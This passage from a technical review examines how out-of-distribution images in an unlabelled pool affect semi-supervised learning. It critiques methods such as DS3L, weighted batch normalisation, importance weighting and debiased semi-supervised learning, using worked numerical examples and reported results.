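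Images from other classes can improve accuracy when they are correctly labelled. In another experiment, Oliver and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet without the 252 classes that resembled any CIFAR-10 class, then fine-tuned it on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. The error rate was 12.9%, compared with 20.3% for the labelled CIFAR-10 images alone and 13.1% for the best semi-supervised method. The ImageNet images had their own labels, so the network was never trained to assign them to the target classes.

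### Why wrong-class images lower accuracy

One explanation is that the network reinforces its own mistakes. If it classifies a truck as a horse and then trains on that pseudo-label, it classifies trucks as horses with more confidence.

Results from UASD, a method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues designed to avoid this, support the explanation. UASD trains on an average of many past predictions, which is less confident than the latest one, and filters out images for which the average is too uncertain. With the vehicles-only pool, the error rate at the end of training was 27.4% without either part, 25.5% with the filter alone, 23.1% with averaging alone and 22.6% with both. Averaging helped more than filtering and made the pool slightly useful, since training on labels alone gave 23.8%.

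In *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data* (2020), Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues studied where OOD samples lie relative to the decision boundary, the line at which the predicted class changes. They used two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, with six labelled points and 2,000 unlabelled ones. They trained a small network with VAT and added OOD points either close to the boundary between the crescents or far from it.

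VAT penalises predictions that change when the input moves slightly, which only happens near the decision boundary. Training therefore moves the boundary away from unlabelled points and into empty space. With clean data, that space is the gap between the crescents. OOD points in the gap push the boundary out of it and into one of the classes. An OOD point far from the boundary has almost no effect because its prediction is already stable.

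The accuracies fit this account. Training on the labelled points alone gave 84.4% accuracy. With OOD points near the boundary, VAT reached 87.3% at 25% contamination, 83.4% at 50% and 82.4% at 75%. With faraway points, VAT classified everything correctly at all three levels. But when Zhao and colleagues added batch normalisation to the network, faraway points lowered the accuracy to 60.7% at 25% contamination and to 50%, the same as guessing, at the two higher levels.

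They found the same pattern with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using 100 labelled images and 50% contamination. Pictures of clothing served as faraway OOD images. For images near the boundary, they blended pairs of different digits. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Method | No OOD images | Clothing | Blended digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT, no batch normalisation | 97.1 | 97.0 | 95.4 |
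| VAT, with batch normalisation | 97.2 | 75.0 | 89.9 |
| Π-model, no batch normalisation | 95.3 | 95.2 | 91.1 |
| Π-model, with batch normalisation | 95.3 | 84.8 | 86.9 |

The harm done by far-OOD images depends on the design of the network, so Chen, Fu and colleagues' finding that images of house numbers barely affected FixMatch may not carry over to other methods and networks.

The evidence about the boundary is weaker, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately placed the OOD samples between classes. A truck resembles some animals more than others, but it doesn't have to lie between any two of them. *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) still calls the reasons for the damage unclear.

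### What batch normalisation does to a mixed batch

Batch normalisation is a layer that rescales each feature, meaning each number the network computes from an image, using the feature's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the current batch:

$$t = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, which we can set to 1 and 0 here. In a clean batch, the rescaled feature then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

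Suppose half of a batch is ID, with feature values centred at 0, and the other half is OOD, with values centred at 10. Both halves have variance 1. The batch mean is 5. The batch variance is the variance within each half plus the squared distance of each half from the mean, or 1 + 25 = 26, so the standard deviation is about 5.1. Normalization turns an ID value of 0 into (0 − 5)/5.1 = −0.98 and shrinks the standard deviation of the ID values from 1 to about 0.2. The feature now mostly separates ID from OOD images, and the differences among the ID images, which the classifier needs, are about a fifth as large.

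The shift also varies from batch to batch. If 40% of a batch is OOD, the ID values are centred at −0.8, and if 60% is OOD, they are centred at −1.2. In random batches of 100 images from a half-contaminated pool, the OOD share is typically between 40% and 60%. The same ID image's value can therefore move by 0.4, or two of the new standard deviations, depending on the other images in its batch.

Batch normalisation causes a further problem after training, when it uses running averages of the means and variances from earlier batches. If labelled and unlabelled images go through the network in separate batches, these averages combine statistics from both. With equal shares of clean labelled batches and the mixed batches above, the running mean would be 2.5 and the running variance 13.5. The network would then shift and squeeze every test image in a way it never did with the labelled training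 images.

A common remedy, which Oliver and colleagues used, is to leave the unlabelled batches out of the running averages. This corrects the values used after training, but the network still learns from distorted features in the unlabelled batches. On the crescents, Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy with this remedy falls from 89.7% to 87.0% and then to 81.0% as contamination rises. They give the same three numbers for faraway and boundary points, so one row was probably copied by mistake.

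Down-weighting an image in the loss doesn't solve the problem either. Even an image with weight zero still counts towards the mean and variance of its batch. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the weights in the normalisation as well:

$$\mu_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \sigma_w^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i (x_i-\mu_w)^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If all ID images have weight 1 and all OOD images weight 0, the ID features are exactly what they would be in a clean batch. Zhao and colleagues prove this for perfect weights, but learned weights are rarely perfect. For the batch in the example, other weights give these results:

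| Weight of OOD images | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Centre of ID features | Spread of ID features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | −0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.4 | −0.07 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.1 removes most of the shift but leaves the ID features three times too narrow, because the variance depends on the squared distance of the OOD images. Faraway images therefore need a weight of almost exactly zero, but they are also the easiest to recognise.

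### Learning the weights: DS3L

Tens of thousands of weights are too many to set by hand. *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced DS3L, a method that learns the weights during training, using the labelled images to judge which unlabelled images are useful.

DS3L has a weighting function $w(x;\alpha)$, which is a small neural network with parameters $\alpha$. Its input is an unlabelled image and its output is that image's weight. The classifier has its own parameters $\theta$. For any given $\alpha$, the inner problem is to train the classifier on $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled images:

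$$\hat\theta(\alpha) = \arg\min_\theta\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w(x_j;\alpha)\,\Omega(x_j;\theta)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the loss on an unlabelled image. In the main experiments it was the squared difference between the predictions for an image and a noisy copy of it. The outer problem is to find the weighting function whose classifier has the lowest loss on the labelled images:

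$$\hat\alpha = \arg\min_\alpha\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_{\hat\theta(\alpha)}(x_i), y_i)$$

This is a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. Solving it exactly would require training a complete classifier for every candidate $\alpha$. DS3L instead alternates between single steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones.
2. Update the classifier by one gradient step on the weighted loss, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta L_{inner}(\theta_t, \alpha_t)$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the step size.
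3. Compute the labelled loss of the updated classifier, $L_{outer}(\theta_{t+1})$.
4. Work out how that loss would have changed with slightly different weights, and update the weighting function accordingly: $\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t - \eta_\alpha \nabla_\alpha L_{outer}(\theta_{t+1})$.

The calculation in step 4 is possible because $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on the weights through step 2. For the weight $w_j$ of a single unlabelled image, the chain rule gives

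$$\frac{\partial L_{outer}(\theta_{t+1})}{\partial w_j} = -\eta_\theta\; \nabla_\theta L_{outer}(\theta_{t+1}) \cdot \nabla_\theta \Omega(x_j;\theta_t)$$

The weight should go up if the two gradients point in similar directions, since a step that lowers the loss on the unlabelled image then lowers the labelled loss too. Suppose a classifier has two parameters and the labelled gradient is (1, 0). An unlabelled image with gradient (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with the labelled gradient, so its weight rises. If the image's gradient is (−1, 3), the dot product is −1 and the weight falls. An image with gradient (0, 5) has a dot product of 0, so its weight stays the same even though it moves the classifier a long way. The labelled images don't show whether that movement is good or bad.

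Each round needs an extra forward and backward pass through both networks, so training takes about three times as long as with an ordinary semi-supervised method.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested DS3L on MNIST, with 60 labelled images from six of the ten digits and 30,000 unlabelled images, and on the six-animal CIFAR-10 task, with 20,000 unlabelled images. On both, many of the standard methods were less accurate than training on the labelled images alone once 40% of the unlabelled images came from the wrong classes. DS3L was still more accurate than training on the labelled images alone at 60%. The paper claims a gain at "more than 60%", which goes slightly beyond this evidence because, according to He and colleagues, its curves stop at about that level.

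With a fixed pool, 60% contamination still leaves 12,000 useful unlabelled digits for 60 labelled ones, and 8,000 unlabelled animals for 2,400 labelled ones. A method that makes use of these images can therefore still improve on training with labels alone. The paper does not compare against a network trained on only the in-distribution part of the pool, which would have shown how much of the possible gain the weights achieved.

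Guo, Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the weights separate ID from OOD images, and compared them with a simple detector based on the classifier's confidence. At 10% contamination on CIFAR-10, the weights had an AUROC of 0.956 and the detector 0.923. At 60%, both were less reliable, with the weights at 0.895 and the detector at 0.850. On MNIST, the weights had an AUROC of at least 0.96 at every level.

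### One weight per image, per cluster or for the whole pool

A weighting function gives similar images similar weights. Ren, Yeh and Schwing (2020), in *Not All Unlabeled Data are Equal*, instead learned a separate weight for every unlabelled image. They also used a more thorough estimate of what a change in weight would do. DS3L looks one training step ahead, whereas their method estimates how the fully trained classifier would change:

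$$\frac{\partial L_{val}}{\partial w_j} = -\nabla L_{val}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \Omega(x_j)$$

$L_{val}$ is the loss on a labelled validation set. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how much changing each parameter would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Inverting it for a whole network is impractical, so they inverted it only for the last layer.

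On ordinary CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images, the method reduced the error of UDA, a consistency method, from 8.8% to 5.5%. Learning a weight for each unlabelled image also gave better results than tuning one weight for the whole pool. But the method used another 1,024 labelled images as its validation set. UDA without learned weights had an error of 5.9% with 1,000 labelled training images, so training on the validation images would probably have brought most of the same gain. Ren and colleagues did not test the method on images from the wrong classes. In their experiments, the weights served to limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels on ID images. On simple two-dimensional data, the method gave the lowest weights to points just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

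Learning one weight per unlabelled image means setting tens of thousands of weights using far fewer labels. Zhao and colleagues instead grouped similar unlabelled images into clusters and learned one weight per cluster, with 20 clusters for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. This works only if the clusters are fairly pure, because no single weight suits a cluster that is half ID and half OOD.

On MNIST with 50% blended digits, the accuracy of one version of their method rose from 93.7% with two clusters to 96.3% with 20. They conclude that the number of clusters matters little, but these differences are as large as the accuracy loss they wanted to repair. Plain VAT without batch normalisation reached 95.4% at the same contamination. If the networks in the cluster experiment also lacked batch normalisation, as in the main tests with blended digits, only the version with 20 clusters clearly did better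 than plain VAT.

Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the effect of a weight. One estimates it a single step ahead, as DS3L does. The other approximates the inverse Hessian for the whole network by summing a series. On the crescents with faraway OOD points, the series gave an accuracy of 55% with one term, 91% with five and 100% with ten, which suggests that crude estimates can lower accuracy. But the single-step method also reached 100%, even though Zhao and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the crudest form of the series, so the quality of the estimate can't be the whole explanation.

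They report a 10% increase over the plain Π-model with 75% clothing images, and a similar increase over plain VAT with 75% blended digits. In the six-animal task at 75% contamination, their result was 4.5% higher than L2RW's, an earlier method of learning weights. In *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao (2022) reports on a later version and concludes that the gains depend on weighted batch normalisation, together with either clusters or a penalty on the weights. This version updates the weights only every fifth step and considers only the last layer, so it takes 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as the underlying method, compared with about three times for the other methods of this type.

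### What the safety theorem guarantees

Guo, Zhang and colleagues call DS3L safe, and in their abstract they promise results at least as good as those from training on the labelled images alone. If they are right, keeping an unlabelled pool would carry no risk, which would settle whether to keep or discard it.

The theorem behind the claim is about the average loss on the labelled training images:

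$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The theorem states that $\hat R(\hat\theta) \le \hat R(\theta_{SL})$, where $\hat\theta$ is the DS3L classifier and $\theta_{SL}$ is the classifier trained on labels alone. But the paper defines $\theta_{SL}$ as the classifier with the lowest possible $\hat R$, so no classifier of the same kind can have a lower one, whatever data it trains on. The inequality can therefore hold only as an equality, and the theorem amounts to the claim that DS3L fits the labelled training images exactly as well as ordinary training does.

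That has little to do with accuracy on new images. A modern network can fit 60 labelled digits almost perfectly in countless ways, some of which classify new digits well and others badly. In the crescents example, the network trained on the six labelled points alone classified 84.4% of the test points correctly, while the one that also used a suitable pool classified all of them correctly. A perfect fit to the six points is compatible with either result. If the loss on labelled images reliably predicted the loss on new ones, unlabelled images would be unnecessary. The paper's conclusion does add the words "in term of the empirical risk", meaning the training loss, but its abstract doesn't.

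A separate theorem deals with the true loss on the target distribution, $R$. It compares the weighting function that DS3L selects, $\hat\alpha$, with the best possible one, $\alpha^*$. The printed version defines $\alpha^*$ as the function with the highest loss, which must be a slip. With that corrected, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(\hat\theta(\hat\alpha)) \le R(\hat\theta(\alpha^*)) + \frac{3\lambda + \sqrt{4d\ln n + 8\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

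where $d$ is the number of parameters in the weighting function and $\lambda$ limits how quickly the loss can change with them. This adds what the safety theorem lacks. If the weighting function is able to set all weights to zero, then labels-only training is among the options, and the best option can't be worse than that. DS3L could then be worse than labels-only training by at most the last term.

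However, the last term is large. For a loss between 0 and 1, 95% confidence and the 2,400 labelled images of the animal task, it is about 1.1 for a weighting function with 100 parameters, even without the part that contains $\lambda$, so any possible loss satisfies the bound. With the 60 labelled digits, it is about 5.3. The formula is more useful as a guide to how many weights to learn. For 2,400 labelled images, it gives about 0.5 for 20 cluster weights and about 16 for 20,000 individual weights.

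Applying the bound to DS3L is also a problem because the bound treats the labelled loss as a fair estimate of the true loss for every candidate weighting function. This is reasonable if the labelled images in the outer problem are new to the classifier, but DS3L also trains the classifier on those images in the inner problem. In the extreme case, a classifier that memorises all the labelled images has a labelled loss of zero under any weights, so the outer problem provides no basis for choosing between good and bad weights. A separate validation set, such as the one Ren and colleagues used, avoids this but uses labels that could have gone into training. Debiased semi-supervised learning corrects the training objective itself instead of learning weights for it.

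### Later tests

Zhao and colleagues reran DS3L for comparison and found that their own method did better, especially at high contamination. But they learned their weights using a separate validation set, while DS3L had only the labelled training images. In the MNIST experiments there were 100 labelled training images and up to 10,000 validation images. They report that 25 validation images were enough for stable results, which makes the comparison less unequal than it appears from those counts. Their method also did better than a version of DS3L that differs only in using a validation set.

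Jia, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments*, argue that earlier work took a static view and mistook good performance under particular conditions for robustness across the whole range of possible mismatches. This criticism is relevant to DS3L, whose published results cover two image sets and contamination of up to about 60%.

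He and colleagues did not include DS3L in their experiments with a fixed set of ID images, but they did test five other methods designed to be robust to unseen classes. The table gives the accuracy in per cent with no OOD images and with the largest number of them, for CIFAR-10 with 100 labelled images and CIFAR-100 with 1,000:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, most OOD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, most OOD |
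|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| UASD | 61.8 | 61.8 | 41.5 | 41.1 |
| CAFA | 65.2 | 64.0 | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| MTCF | 77.2 | 69.2 | 24.8 | 22.2 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3 | 47.3 | 36.7 | 29.2 |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2 | 50.9 | 44.8 | 24.1 |

UASD was almost unaffected by contamination, but it gained almost nothing from a clean pool. OpenMatch and Fix-A-Step lost so much accuracy that they did worse than training on the labelled images alone. MixMatch, a standard method with no special protection, fell from 73.1% to 67.6% on CIFAR-10 but remained more accurate than four of the five robust methods. On CIFAR-100 with the most contaminated pool, none of the 14 methods, standard or robust, did better than training on the labelled images alone.

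These accuracies are low for such methods. FixMatch reached only 61.2% on CIFAR-10 with a clean pool, whereas Ren and colleagues list it at about 95% with 250 labelled images. The tasks differ, but so large a gap suggests that the networks in He and colleagues' experiments were poorly trained, and the methods might rank differently with better training. The results are still a reason not to assume that a method is safe just because its designers intended it to be.

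There is good evidence that learned weights can reduce the harm from wrong-class images, but most of it comes from the methods' developers. The 2024 review by Guo, Jia and colleagues, which has the same first author as DS3L, still lists when mismatched unlabelled data help or harm as an unsolved theoretical problem.

In practice, finding out whether a pool is safe to use means training with and without it and comparing the results on held-out labelled images. This takes more labels than people who need semi-supervised learning usually have. Oliver and colleagues consider a validation set a tenth the size of the labelled training set realistic, which would be 240 images in the animal task. At an accuracy of 76%, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, larger than any loss at the best stopping point in Chen, Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Testing both networks on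 the same images reduces the noise, but Oliver and colleagues found that with validation sets of this relative size, even the differences between methods were too noisy to rank them.

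## Unbiased training objectives and what contamination does to them

DS3L learns its weights from labelled images, whereas an older approach derives weights from probability theory so that the weighted loss is an unbiased objective.

### Importance weighting

Suppose training samples come from a distribution with probabilities $p(x,y)$, and the target distribution has probabilities $q(x,y)$. Importance weighting multiplies each sample's loss by $w(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y)$. The expected value of the weighted loss is

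$$\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y) = L_{target}(f)$$

The training probabilities cancel, leaving the true loss. For example, suppose half of a clinic's patients are over 60, but only 20% of its training data comes from them. Each older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If a model's average loss is 0.4 on older patients and 0.1 on younger ones, the unweighted training loss is about 0.16. The weighted loss is about 0.25, which is the true loss on the clinic's patients.

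The cancellation requires that everything in the target distribution can also occur in training. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted loss is then unbiased. Training samples that could never come from the target distribution do no harm, because their weight is zero. But if part of the target distribution never occurs in training, the expected weighted loss is too low for every model. In one of their examples, the target data lie in four squares and the training data lie only in the two on the left. Importance weighting worked well when the labels on the right followed the same pattern as those on the left, but when the pattern on the right was reversed, the classifier was no better than guessing.

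Large weights are costly even when they are correct. The table shows the effective sample size of 1,000 training samples for the clinic, depending on how many of them come from older patients:

| Share of older patients in training | Weight of an older patient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |

At a share of 1%, ten patients carry half the total weight, so the loss depends heavily on which ten they happen to be.

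Contamination alone doesn't cause such large weights. If a fraction $r$ of a pool is OOD and the rest comes from the target distribution, the importance weight works out as

$$w(x,y) = \frac{P(\text{ID} \mid x,y)}{1-r}$$

where the numerator is the probability that a sample with this input and label is ID. The weight can't exceed $1/(1-r)$, which is 1.43 for a pool with 30% contamination, and the effective sample size is at least about 70% of the pool. The difficulty is the numerator, because anyone who knew it would already have an ideal OOD detector.

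Fang and colleagues say they know of no unbiased way to estimate importance weights, so the loss with estimated weights is not exactly unbiased either. With deep networks, estimating the importance weights for images also requires good features, which come from a trained network, but training that network requires the importance weights. An earlier method by some of the same researchers alternates between estimating the weights and training the network.

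### Why unbiased weights are usually not the best ones

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, show that unbiased weights usually don't give the most accurate model when data are limited. They work out the best weights for a linear regression on a population with two groups. The outputs of the groups differ by a constant $a$ but depend on the features in the same way. Group 1 makes up a share $p_{tr}$ of the training data and $p_{te}$ of the target data, and the weights give it a share $p$ of the total weight. With $n$ samples, $d$ features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the part of the expected error that depends on the weights is approximately

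$$a^2(p-p_{te})^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{d+1}{n}\left[\frac{p^2}{p_{tr}} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p_{tr}}\right]$$

The first term is the squared bias, which is zero for the unbiased choice $p=p_{te}$. The second is the variance, which is lowest without any weighting, at $p=p_{tr}$. The best choice lies in between:

$$p^* = \frac{p_{te}+\eta\,p_{tr}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,a^2\,p_{tr}(1-p_{tr})}$$

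Take 1,000 samples, 49 features, $a=\sigma=1$, and a group that makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target data:

| Weighting | Share $p$ | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.210 |
| Best | 0.36 | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.107 |
| Unbiased | 0.50 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.139 |

Unbiased weighting gives each sample from the rare group nine times the weight of any other sample, while the best weighting gives it five times. With 10,000 samples, the best share is 0.48, so unbiased weights are nearly optimal.

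Holstege and colleagues also learned the weights for five existing methods on two image datasets and one text dataset, retraining only the last layer of each network. Learned weights improved the targeted accuracy measure in 12 of the 15 cases at the 10% significance level, and in 8 at the 5% level. The largest gain was 5.61%, but only five gains exceeded 1%. These tests used five runs each, and the 10% level is lenient. However, the other training settings had been tuned for the standard weights, which put the learned ones at a disadvantage.

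Another way to limit the variance is to average several sets of weights. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies methods for use when the target distribution is unknown. These methods weight the training samples to make the features uncorrelated, with the aim of stopping a model from relying on features that predict the output only by coincidence. If the features are strongly correlated to begin with, the weights must be very uneven, which increases the variance of the fitted model.

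Yu and colleagues run the same weight-learning procedure $K$ times from different random starting points and average the results. The expected squared error of the averaged weights is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{K}\,\text{variance} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{covariance}$$

where the covariance measures how similar the errors of different runs are. With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.4, averaging ten runs reduces the last two terms from 1 to 0.46, and no number of runs can bring them below 0.4. Averaging also leaves the bias unchanged, so it can't correct a procedure that consistently gives OOD samples too much weight.

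### Do weights matter in networks that fit all their data?

Importance weights change which errors a model makes when it can't fit every training sample. A large network often can fit them all, so it doesn't have to trade one error against another. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still have an effect in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256.

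Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings gave about the same result as no weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the class of a test image. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed at a similar rate, 78%.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Once it classifies a sample correctly, the usual loss on that sample is roughly $e^{-s m}$, where $m$ is the sample's distance from the decision boundary and $s$ is the overall size of the parameters. A weight $w$ changes this to

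$$w\,e^{-s m} = e^{-(s m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to subtracting 5.5 from $sm$, which matters a lot when $sm$ is 2 but very little when it is 200. Larger parameters keep lowering the loss on data the classifier already fits, so $s$ keeps growing. The boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest samples of both classes, wherever the weights first placed it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this behaviour.

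A weight of exactly zero is an exception, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Removing a sample changes the data the network has to fit, whereas a weight of 0.01 may only delay when the network fits that sample. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, leaving out part of one class had a lasting effect on the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't undo it. Filtering out OOD samples can therefore give different results from strongly down-weighting them, even though the weights are almost the same.

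L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights because it stops $s$ from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't restore it. Residual networks with batch normalisation also remained sensitive to the weights, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

De Silva and colleagues dispute that weights are ineffective in deep networks, because changing the weight $\alpha$ on the target loss changed the test error in their experiments. They suggest the weight has an effect because the training loss gets close to zero but never reaches it. That can't fully explain the difference from Byrd and Lipton's results, since the loss never reaches exactly zero in their networks either. The length of training and amount of regularisation are more likely to explain it. Byrd and Lipton found that BERT,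 a language model that people typically fine-tune for three or four passes through the data, needed over 100 passes before the effect of extreme weights stabilised.

Later work supports this reading. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on two digits with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without loss weighting, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With weighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end in the same place. So weighting can matter in practice, but how much depends on when training stops.

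### Removing the bias from semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning has a source of bias even when every sample comes from the target distribution. With $n_l$ labelled and $n_u$ unlabelled samples, the ordinary training loss is

$$\hat L_{SSL}(f) = \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\ell(f(x_i),y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n_u}\sum_{j=1}^{n_u}H(f;x_j)$$

Here $H$ is the loss on an unlabelled sample and $\lambda$ is its weight. In pseudo-labelling, for example, $H$ is low when the model is confident in its prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, point out that the expected value of this loss is

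$$L_{target}(f) + \lambda h(f)$$

where $h(f)$ is the mean of $H$ on the target distribution. The bias $\lambda h(f)$ doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, and it favours models that are more confident than they should be. Schmutz and colleagues show this with two classes of points that overlap in part of their range. A network trained on 25,000 labelled points learned the correct class probabilities in the overlap. Adding 25,000 unlabelled points with pseudo-labels made the probabilities wrong, even though there was no contamination.

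Their remedy, DeSSL (for debiased semi-supervised learning), subtracts the same loss computed on the labelled samples:

$$\hat L_{DeSSL}(f) = \hat L_{SSL}(f) - \frac{\lambda}{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}H(f;x_i)$$

This is unbiased if labels are missing completely at random, which means that a sample's chance of having a label doesn't depend on its input or its class. Labelled and unlabelled inputs then come from the same distribution, so $H$ has the same mean $h(f)$ in both groups. For any split into labelled and unlabelled samples, the expected value is

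$$L_{target}(f) + \lambda h(f) - \lambda h(f) = L_{target}(f)$$

and since this is true of every split, it is also true on average over all splits.

The assumption holds by design when researchers randomly choose which samples to label. For example, *Semi-supervised Method for Risk Prediction with Doubly Censored EHR Data* (2026) relies on it for a study of type 2 diabetes in which the researchers randomly chose which patients' records to review by hand.

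Training on the labelled samples alone is unbiased too, so the benefit of DeSSL has to come from lower variance. Schmutz and colleagues prove that for a fixed model, the best $\lambda$ reduces the variance of the loss estimate to

$$\left(1-\frac{n_u}{n_l+n_u}\,\rho^2\right)\times\text{the variance with labels only}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the labelled loss $\ell$ and the unlabelled loss $H$. With 4,000 labelled images, 46,000 unlabelled ones and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 23%, which is equivalent to having about 1,200 more labelled images. If $\lambda$ is more than twice its best value, the variance is higher than with labels only.

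The best $\lambda$ is hard to find because it depends on the covariance of the two losses, and estimates from a few labels were too unstable to use. Schmutz and colleagues instead estimated it from the CIFAR-10 test set and got 0.66 for FixMatch, 1.67 for a method that minimises the uncertainty of predictions, and 31.16 for pseudo-labelling.

The proof of unbiasedness assumes a model chosen independently of the data, but training fits the model to the data. In pseudo-labelling without a confidence threshold, for example, $H$ is the negative logarithm of the highest predicted probability. For a correctly classified labelled image, this equals the labelled loss, so the two terms cancel when $\lambda=1$. Once the network classifies all labelled images correctly, only the unlabelled loss remains, and training can lower it by making the network more confident about the unlabelled images. Schmutz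 and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for fitting the model to the data, but it includes a term that grows with the model's flexibility.

### What the experiments found

Schmutz and colleagues first tried to add the correction to the original FixMatch. Training was very unstable, and the resulting models were much worse than models trained on labels alone. They suspected that the two losses were too weakly correlated, because FixMatch alters only the unlabelled images heavily. They therefore added heavily altered images to the labelled loss as well. The table gives accuracies in per cent with 4,000 labels for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100:

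| | Labels only | Modified FixMatch | Modified and debiased | Original FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 87.3 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, worst class | 70.1 | 82.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | 62.6 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| CIFAR-100, worst class | 28.0 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 29.0 |

The correction clearly improved the modified version, especially on the worst class. But the modification itself had lowered accuracy, and the debiased version only matched the original FixMatch on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 results come from a single run.

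The evidence for better calibration is more consistent. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. On MNIST with 1,000 labels, debiased pseudo-labelling was about as accurate as ordinary pseudo-labelling and better calibrated at every $\lambda$ tested. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it was better calibrated at both small and large $\lambda$, and at large $\lambda$ it was also more accurate. One would expect better calibration because the correction removes a reward for confidence.

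They also tested pseudo-labelling on five small sets of medical images. One was DermaMNIST, which contains skin images and has one class far more common than the others. With 1,000 labels, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 26.9% with labels only, 22.0% with ordinary pseudo-labelling and 28.8% with the debiased version. The ordinary method pseudo-labelled too many images as the common class. The debiased version's gain over labels only is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

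The paper says that debiased models are never worse than their ordinary counterparts, but its results include small exceptions. Ordinary pseudo-labelling was 85.8% accurate on chest images for pneumonia, against 84.4% for the debiased version, and it was also slightly more accurate on blood cells. Both differences are within the margin of error. Debiasing made little difference to the Π-model, Mean Teacher and VAT.

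### What OOD samples do to the correction

Now suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the unlabelled pool is OOD, while all the labelled samples are ID. Labels are then no longer missing completely at random, because an image from a wrong class can only be unlabelled. Let $h_{ID}$ and $h_{OOD}$ be the model's mean unlabelled loss on ID and OOD samples. The unlabelled pool has a mean of $(1-\varepsilon)h_{ID}+\varepsilon h_{OOD}$, but the correction still subtracts $h_{ID}$. The expected value of the DeSSL loss becomes

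$$L_{target} + \lambda\left[(1-\varepsilon)h_{ID}+\varepsilon h_{OOD}-h_{ID}\right] = L_{target} + \lambda\varepsilon\,(h_{OOD}-h_{ID})$$

With $\lambda=1$, $\varepsilon=0.4$, $h_{OOD}=0.9$ and $h_{ID}=0.2$, the remaining bias is 0.28. The ordinary loss would have a bias of 0.48, so the correction removes less than half of it.

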